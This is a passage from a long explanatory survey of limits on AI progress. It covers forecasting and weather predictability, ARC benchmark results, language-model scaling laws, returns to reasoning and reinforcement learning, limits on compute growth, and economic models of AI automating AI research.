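- The information is missing. No amount of thought will reveal a card that the dealer hasn't turned over, although a new measurement or a better reading of old ones can sometimes help.
- Nobody has trained the skill. People may do the task well every day, but the system has had too little suitable practice.

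Forecasting shows how the limits set by missing information work. Suppose that all the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower scores are better. On average, the ideal forecast of 70 percent scores

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

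Suppose the available evidence gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning an election. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 70 percent averages 0.21, one who says 60 percent averages 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50 percent averages 0.25. Even a perfect reasoner could therefore improve on the 60 percent forecast by only 0.01. This limit applies only to forecasters who have the same information. Someone with a better poll might know that the chance is 95 percent and average about 0.05, and AI can read far more than a person can. Small gains can also matter, since they accumulate over many forecasts.

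*AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions will probably turn out to be wrong. A tie between AI systems and expert teams at forecasting wouldn't settle the matter, because both might have reached the ceiling, or the AI systems might be about to overtake the experts. If the scores then stayed level for years, a ceiling near human performance would look much more likely.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

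Weather forecasters know much more about the limit on their forecasts, because they can measure how quickly small errors grow. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, restarted a computer weather simulation from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four days of simulated time, until in the second month they had nothing in common. At that rate, a rounding error of about one part in 4,000 grows as large as the number itself in about twelve doublings, or 48 days.

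If errors double at a constant rate, the length of a useful forecast is

doubling time × log₂(largest useful error / starting error)

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once its error reaches 8 degrees. A starting error of a quarter of a degree reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Making the measurements about a thousand times more accurate adds ten doublings, or twenty days. The limits camp expects logarithmic returns like these, but they have no ceiling, because a smaller starting error always adds more time.

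In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that there might be a limit to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to the larger features. Each improvement in the detail of measurements therefore extends the forecast by less. If the first improvement adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, then infinitely many improvements add only four days. Yudkowsky used a similar halving series to fit infinitely many gains into four years, whereas in Lorenz's argument the halving limits the total gain. Lorenz estimated that the largest weather patterns are predictable a few weeks ahead, and meteorologists usually put the limit for daily forecasts at about two weeks.

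Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested that limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They used GraphCast, a DeepMind neural network that learned to predict the weather from decades of data. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they worked backwards from GraphCast's errors to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have made each forecast more accurate. With those changes, the average error ten days ahead fell by 86 percent, and the forecasts were still better than a simple baseline after more than 30 days.

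But nobody could have made those forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the changes. Their result shows that GraphCast could have forecast a month ahead from the right starting conditions, but not how a forecaster could find those conditions in time.

Some of the changes probably compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another neural network, Pangu-Weather, the largest drop in its error was 21 percent, in forecasts four days ahead. Neural networks may also be the wrong tool for testing Lorenz's limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the atmosphere is predictable without limit. The two-week limit is less certain than it used to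 be, but nobody has beaten it with information available on the day of the forecast.

Better software can still help forecasters get more out of the measurements they have. Beyond that, they need more satellites, balloons and weather stations, which extra compute can't replace.

### Skills that don't carry over

The third kind of ceiling, missing training, is easiest to recognise in tasks that people already do well, such as the ARC games. In July 2026 ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Neither test requires language or specialist knowledge. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because ARC-AGI-3 also penalises extra moves. A model that finished every level with about 3.6 times as many moves as a person would also score 7.8 percent. Even so, averaging the two scores would hide a large difference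 between the model's abilities.

The ARC Prize Foundation also tested whether help with some games carries over to others. It hired researchers to write supporting software for three games, then tried it on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With one program, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Evidently the model could read the screen and send commands well enough, and in the first game it had lacked only a suitable strategy.

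These results count against the expectation that skill at one kind of reasoning automatically brings skill at another. Feigenbaum's principle that competence comes mainly from knowledge of a field may still partly hold, though models now get that knowledge from training instead of interviews. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly describes reasoning models as dependent on knowledge of a field and on answers a computer can check. But this kind of limit can rise quickly. Less than two months after GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on the games even in the standard setup.

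The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses such uneven results to caution both camps that neither excellent performance on one kind of task nor an occasional failure at something obvious shows whether a system has broad ability.

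## 2020 to 2026: what ten times more computing power buys a language model

The GPT and Claude models tested on ARC are language models, and most of their knowledge comes from training on a single task, predicting the next piece of a text. Extra compute for this training improves a system that people use for law, chemistry and programming, whereas extra compute for a chess program improves only its chess. Researchers have been measuring the size of that broader improvement since 2020.

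### Loss and the 2020 scaling law

Training starts with a stage called pretraining. The model gets text in short pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in twenty gives 3.0, and certainty gives zero. Researchers average the loss over text that the model hasn't trained on. They also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, the same as guessing at random among 20 equally likely tokens.

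Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The design of the network hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss followed a power law in training compute, C:

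loss is proportional to 1 / C^0.05

Ten to the power of 0.05 is 1.12, so ten times the compute divides the loss by 1.12, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the law gives these results:

| Training compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 10.8 |
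| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power cuts loss by 11 percent but perplexity by 28 percent, so the size of the improvement depends on the measure, as it does in chess. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was flattening, but noted that it had to do so before loss reached zero.

### A floor under the loss

The 2020 study also advised that, given ten times the compute, developers should make a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

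*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong, based on more than 400 trained models. When the computing budget grows tenfold, model size and training data should each grow about 3.2 times. Part of the earlier error came from using the same training schedule for every run. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, and a run that stops before that stage performs worse than it could.

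Hoffmann's team tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a wide range of tests, although Gopher had four times as many parameters and had used the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new rule was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and about four times the compute for one the size of Google's PaLM.

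Their formula also contained a term that no amount of compute removes:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its data grow. E stays constant because text is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got 1.82. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early.

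The difference affects how much improvement is left. With the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and more compute could remove only 0.16 of that. Ten times the compute would remove about a third of the 0.16, lowering the total loss by less than 3 percent, while unlimited compute would lower it by 8 percent. With the original fit, more compute could remove 0.23, almost 50 percent more.

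The floor limits how well anything can predict text, not how capable a model can be. To reach it, a model would have to predict the next line of a new proof as well as the earlier lines allow. The formula is also not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes such curves as local empirical models because different experiments give different slopes.

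### The losses that companies published in 2026

AI companies rarely share these measurements for their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should use loss as a common measure of progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

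The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. This is equivalent to perplexity falling by 2 percent a year and then by 14 percent a year.

This could be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute at once. If so, the steep stretch comes from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once. The data fit both explanations. They also don't test the scaling law, because they show loss over time and not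 against compute.

### Why a small drop in loss can matter a lot

Ten times the compute cuts loss by only 11 percent. According to Weights & Biases, a software company, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team has argued that small improvements still bring large changes in behaviour, because a model that predicts text better must have found more of the structure behind it.

There is also a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose that a task requires n correct tokens in a row. The chance of getting them all right is

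success = e^(−n × average loss on those tokens)

In the table, the loss on the tokens that matter starts at 0.05, which means the model assigns each of them a probability of about 95 percent. This loss falls by a third with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per token | Success at a 10-token task | Success at a 100-token task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 72% | 3.6% |
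| 100 | 0.022 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 86% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 91% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 94% | 52% |

The first tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the success rate by five on the long task but by less than 1.2 on the short one. The same increase would look like a new ability to someone who tested only long tasks, and as if progress were nearly over to someone who tested only short ones. Real tasks are more forgiving because many different answers can be right and a model can correct its mistakes.

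Much of the improvement in language models also doesn't show up in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). OpenAI had found two uses for compute besides pretraining.

### Longer reasoning

One way to use more computing power is to let the model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent model built for this. The company's charts showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, rising by the same amount each time compute grew by the same factor.

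In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord worked out from those charts that a hundredfold increase in compute at run time raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. He found roughly the same rate of improvement for several other models and tests, though some leveled off earlier.

OpenAI had also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, the second new use for compute. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps behind correct answers more likely. Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement came from this training and how much from the extra reasoning it made possible. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's first reasoning model with the model he assumed it was built from, first with answers of equal length and then with the newer model reasoning for up to about 30 times as long.

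| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This evidence comes from one pair of models from one company. If the pattern is general, it changes who pays for progress, because a developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for 30 times as much reasoning every time the model answers a question.

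### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scales much worse in Ord's analysis. Increasing its compute a hundredfold raised o1's score only from about 33 to 66 percent, half the slope of the other chart. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times the compute. The later o3 model fits the pattern. Across the two models, a 10,000-fold increase in compute raised the score on another version of the exam from 26 to 88 percent.

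He also made a rough comparison with pretraining, based partly on the Hex experiments. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He estimated that a similar improvement would take about 1,000 times as much compute at run time or a million times as much reinforcement learning. One reason is that pretraining provides feedback on every token, while a long chain of reasoning may be marked right or wrong only once.

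Reinforcement learning still improved models for little extra compute at first, because it started from almost nothing. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total compute for training by only 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, as xAI indicated for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period of gains for little extra compute was nearly over, and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

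Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) pointed out that the estimate of 10,000 is based on little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes came from a handful of points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one experiment at much smaller scales, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one.

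Other results since then are mixed. Devvrit, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and found that gains follow S-curves, which eventually level off. Microsoft AI (2026) reported steady gains over many thousands of training steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, but each further gain of the same size took several times as many steps as the last.

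Reasoning at run time has advanced beyond what Ord's 2025 data covered. Tillman (2026) writes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Developers also run many copies of a model in parallel. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord has estimated that using ten times as many agents achieves only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. A team of four needed twice the tokens of a single agent but could finish in half the time. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that such swarms will bring dramatic gains.

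Ord's arithmetic has held up better than his broader claim that the growth of pretraining had stalled. That claim fits OpenAI's curve up to 2025, but in 2026 the loss on that curve began falling seven times as fast.

### Why it matters that a program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning requires grading a huge number of attempts, so it works best where a program can do the grading, as in mathematics and coding. Automatic checking also matters when the model is run. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, but without a program that recognises the correct answer, the user has no way to tell which of the 100 to believe.

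In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord warned that benchmarks have become less representative because reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that developers can grade and care enough about to train, which are often the skills that benchmarks measure. Pretraining, by contrast, improved nearly everything at once.

### The record up to December 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index used 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Scores on a single benchmark stop rising once models get nearly everything right, and combining benchmarks avoids this problem. Like Elo, the index has no natural zero.

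The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best. A week later it reported a rough tie with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. (Anthropic also keeps an internal index of its own.)

The index rose only about half as fast before 2024. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speedup came with the first reasoning models and at first occurred only at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor about a year later. Each company seems to have roughly doubled its pace once. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains both speedups, they came from a new use for compute and may not happen again.

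Any given level of ability has become much cheaper to run. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost was falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. For example, models needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, and 5 million that December. Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to answer a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

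The 13-fold fall in cost does not apply to the best available performance, because developers keep spending more on it. The true fall may also be slower than 13-fold, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. The price of renting compute has historically fallen by about 30 percent a year, so the same money buys 1.4 times as much each year, and spending has to rise 2.8-fold for training compute to grow fourfold.

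If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, its 14 points a year divide up roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Growth per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 2 |
| More spending | 2.8-fold | 6 |
| Better algorithms and data | 3-fold | 6 |
| Total | 12-fold | 14 |

By this calculation, ten times the effective compute adds about 13 points, a little less than a year of progress at the current rate. The figure is rough because the estimates of growth are older than the latest models and don't treat longer reasoning separately.

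The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better model design as much as 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, they come to 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. The training runs were tiny by current standards, and companies have methods and data they don't publish, so the experiment may understate progress at the leading laboratories. The results still suggest that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better selection of text.

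Hardware explains little of the fall in running costs. Chips become about twice as energy-efficient every two years, as jyn (2026) notes in *tokens too cheap to meter*. That is a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. For costs to fall 13-fold a year, better models and software must contribute the remaining factor of about nine.

### Two readings of the same curves

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), released by Forethought, Ord argues that the gains from more compute are disappointing. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the 2020 law implies that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Practical methods in computer science seldom involve powers above three. On tests such as AIME, each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required, which is typical of programs that try every possibility. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve but don't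 make the curve less steep.

Naam likewise stresses that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that overcoming diminishing returns requires repeated doublings in efficiency, so progress lasts only as long as engineers keep finding them.

Strong-AI proponents can accept all of this and still be optimistic. Compute has grown exponentially, and threefold yearly improvements in algorithms also compound, even if no single improvement changes the slope. Ord grants that progress has been impressive. When the scaling laws appeared, companies could still afford to increase spending thousands of times over, and systems that replaced much human labour would be worth the price. Ord also points out that people learn without reading an internet's worth of text, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible.

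Extra compute that reduces a model's loss only slightly can also bring a good financial return. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly triple every year, and presents this as a cycle in which compute improves the models and better models bring in revenue. Ord doubts that compute drives revenue so neatly, and thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can buy. Either way, customers have so far paid for the exponential growth in compute that the scaling curves require.

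### How long the inputs can keep growing

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The trend requires spending to grow only 2.8-fold a year, but at that rate a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $170 billion after five years and $1.3 trillion after seven. The supply of chips also shows signs of strain. The price of renting compute rose 30 percent over four months in early 2026, its first sharp increase.

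In an informal forecast, the models of 2028 to 2030 use about 900 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, on systems that draw two gigawatts. That is growth of about threefold a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, slower than the fourfold trend. Growth would then slow further unless an AI company brought in around a trillion dollars a year. Even with that revenue, chip factories might not supply the next comparable increase until the mid-2030s.

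Electricity sets a harder limit. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient, the largest system will need 2.8 times as much electricity each year. Starting from two gigawatts, it would need the world's entire current electricity supply after about seven years. Reinforcement learning would reach this limit sooner if Ord's scaling estimates are right. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and using a million times its total training compute would require five data centres of that size for every GPU in the original.

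The present pace of growth in compute can therefore last until about 2030, but probably not much longer. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 and thinks the boost AI gets from growing compute may halve. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms improved as before, the index would still rise by about eight points a year, based on the rough division above. That assumes researchers could keep finding better algorithms without using more and more compute for their experiments.

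## 2023 to 2026: models of AI improving AI

Once the growth of compute slows, AI progress will depend more on better software, and on whether AI systems can develop it faster than people do. Solomonoff and Moravec wrote equations for AI improving AI decades ago, but had to guess most of the numbers. Since 2023, economists and forecasters have taken a standard equation from the study of economic growth and tried to estimate its numbers from data.

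Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of an AI takeoff was an early attempt to model AI improving AI. According to a reader's summary under the essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson expected AI to contribute to AI research somewhat earlier than to the broader economy. Many later models leave out the broader economy and hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether better software can keep speeding up the search for still better software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists this as one of three possible feedback loops in AI development.

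### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century although the number of researchers kept rising. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the level of technology and L for the number of researchers. In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of research work that a given amount of computing can do. The constant δ sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives a version that is easier to read:

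growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts the same problem for large teams of AI agents. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the rate at which the same researchers can raise it further.

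With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down forever. Jones's explanation for steady growth was that better technology had supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. AI could do this much more directly. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the size of the workforce is compute multiplied by efficiency:

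L = C × A

Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Compute, C, is fixed, so the last exponent determines how the growth rate changes as efficiency, A, rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with efficiency, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If λ is smaller, growth slows. If they are equal, growth is exponential. Forecasters usually write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 at the threshold but can differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 1 and λ/β is 1.2, Ord's r is 1.17.

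The AI systems in this model do not become more intelligent. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of AI labour rather than intelligence. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### What r means in months

More practically, r can be read as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings, adding 50 percent to the work for each doubling gives an r of about 1.7.

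Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Suppose no effort is duplicated, so λ is 1. If r is 1.2, then β is 0.83, the growth rate rises by 12 percent with each doubling, and each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. If r is 0.8, then β is 1.25, and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one month in both cases.

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.2 | Length if r = 0.8 |
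|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 months | 1.00 months |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| 3rd | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| 4th | 0.71 | 1.68 |
| 5th | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| 6th | 0.56 | 2.38 |
| 7th | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| All seven | 5.1 months | 12.5 months |

The two cases separate after seven doublings, when the software is 128 times as efficient as at the start. If r is 1.2, the equation reaches infinity about nine months after the start. If r is 0.8, progress slows and the next seven doublings take three and a half years. Even in this slower case, software efficiency would grow 128-fold in about a year, compared with the roughly twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute at present.

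In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months. They guessed that a huge new workforce of AI systems doing AI research would cut this to a month or two. The chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But Eth and Davidson warned that the first AI systems able to do this research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

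Duplicated effort makes both cases milder. If λ is ½ and r is unchanged, each doubling takes 0.94 or 1.09 times as long as the last, so it would take longer to tell which case applied.

### Estimates of r

People can estimate r while humans still do the research. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One survey of algorithms of all kinds found that the median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. American employment in programming and degrees in computer science grew by about 7 percent a year, so r was about 4. Eth and Davidson set this very rough figure beside estimates from Epoch AI, which make up the rest of the table.

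| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (used in industrial planning) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| True-or-false formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The range for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4, so it included both an explosion (above 1) and a fizzle (below 1). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two later estimates from Epoch AI, 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

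Eth and Davidson adjusted the figures twice. Measurements of training efficiency leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompts and supporting software, and most of the value of new abilities. They thought correcting each omission might double r, which raised their best guess to 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' compute grew every year in the historical data but would not grow in an explosion on fixed hardware. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move most of the estimates across the threshold.

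The historical figures may also overstate λ for AI, because they describe people, who differ in training and taste. A million copies of one model might duplicate one another's work more than a million people would.

r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can do AI research. They infer that an explosion is more likely if such systems arrive soon, while software can still improve a lot.

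### When experiments need compute

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a laboratory's chips can run only ten large experiments a month, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose labour and compute start equally important, and labour then grows a millionfold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of ½, research output does not quite double. With an elasticity of 1 it grows a thousandfold, and with an elasticity of 2 it grows about 250,000-fold.

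In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for the loop. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is still λ > β. If it is 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so r would have to exceed 3 if compute made up two thirds of the research input. If it is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

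They then tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If compute and labor substitute well, the companies should have sharply increased their compute per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute.

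But the models also got bigger, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using instead the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. In theory it cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

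The same 27 data points support an explosion or rule one out, depending on what one assumes researchers need compute for, and the data don't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

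Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the compute bottleneck. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI systems doing the research could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and study the results more thoroughly. They could also work on prompts and supporting software, which need little compute. Most importantly, they could run small experiments and extrapolate to larger ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

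In Whitfill and Wu's equations, though, smaller experiments give only a one-time gain. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousand times smaller, it can do a thousand times as many experiments, but after that increase the bottleneck returns. To avoid it permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones. In the second version, experiments that need less computing power don't help either if companies use the same efficiency gains to build more powerful models, because the experiments then have to grow too.

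Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, dropped the assumption that a company has a fixed supply of chips. In their model, research in one sector helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of tasks elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Such a loop would give governments years rather than months to react, and delays in expanding factories and electricity supplies could give them longer.

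### Improvements that need a large scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a related difficulty by retraining old neural network designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed the remaining factor of only about 2.6 over the eleven years.

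If that result is right, much of the progress credited to researchers came from the growth of compute, since the same ideas would have achieved far less on small machines. It would also make small experiments less reliable, because an innovation that helps at large scale may look worthless in a small test. Eth and Davidson similarly worried that each jump in hardware gave researchers new easy discoveries, and that these would stop if hardware stopped improving.

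Software might improve more than 2.6-fold per decade in an explosion, because today's data centres are already large enough for new methods that work only at that scale. But if the scale stays fixed, such methods might run out sooner than the historical record suggests.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The Jones equation assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for any lack of talent. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces the equation's single workforce with a long list of research tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. More copies of an AI help only with the tasks it can do.

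Software progress then has two effects. It lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it gets more work out of each chip on the tasks that AI already does, which he calls efficiency. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Without growth in capability, the tasks that only humans can do hold up progress, and without growth in efficiency, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

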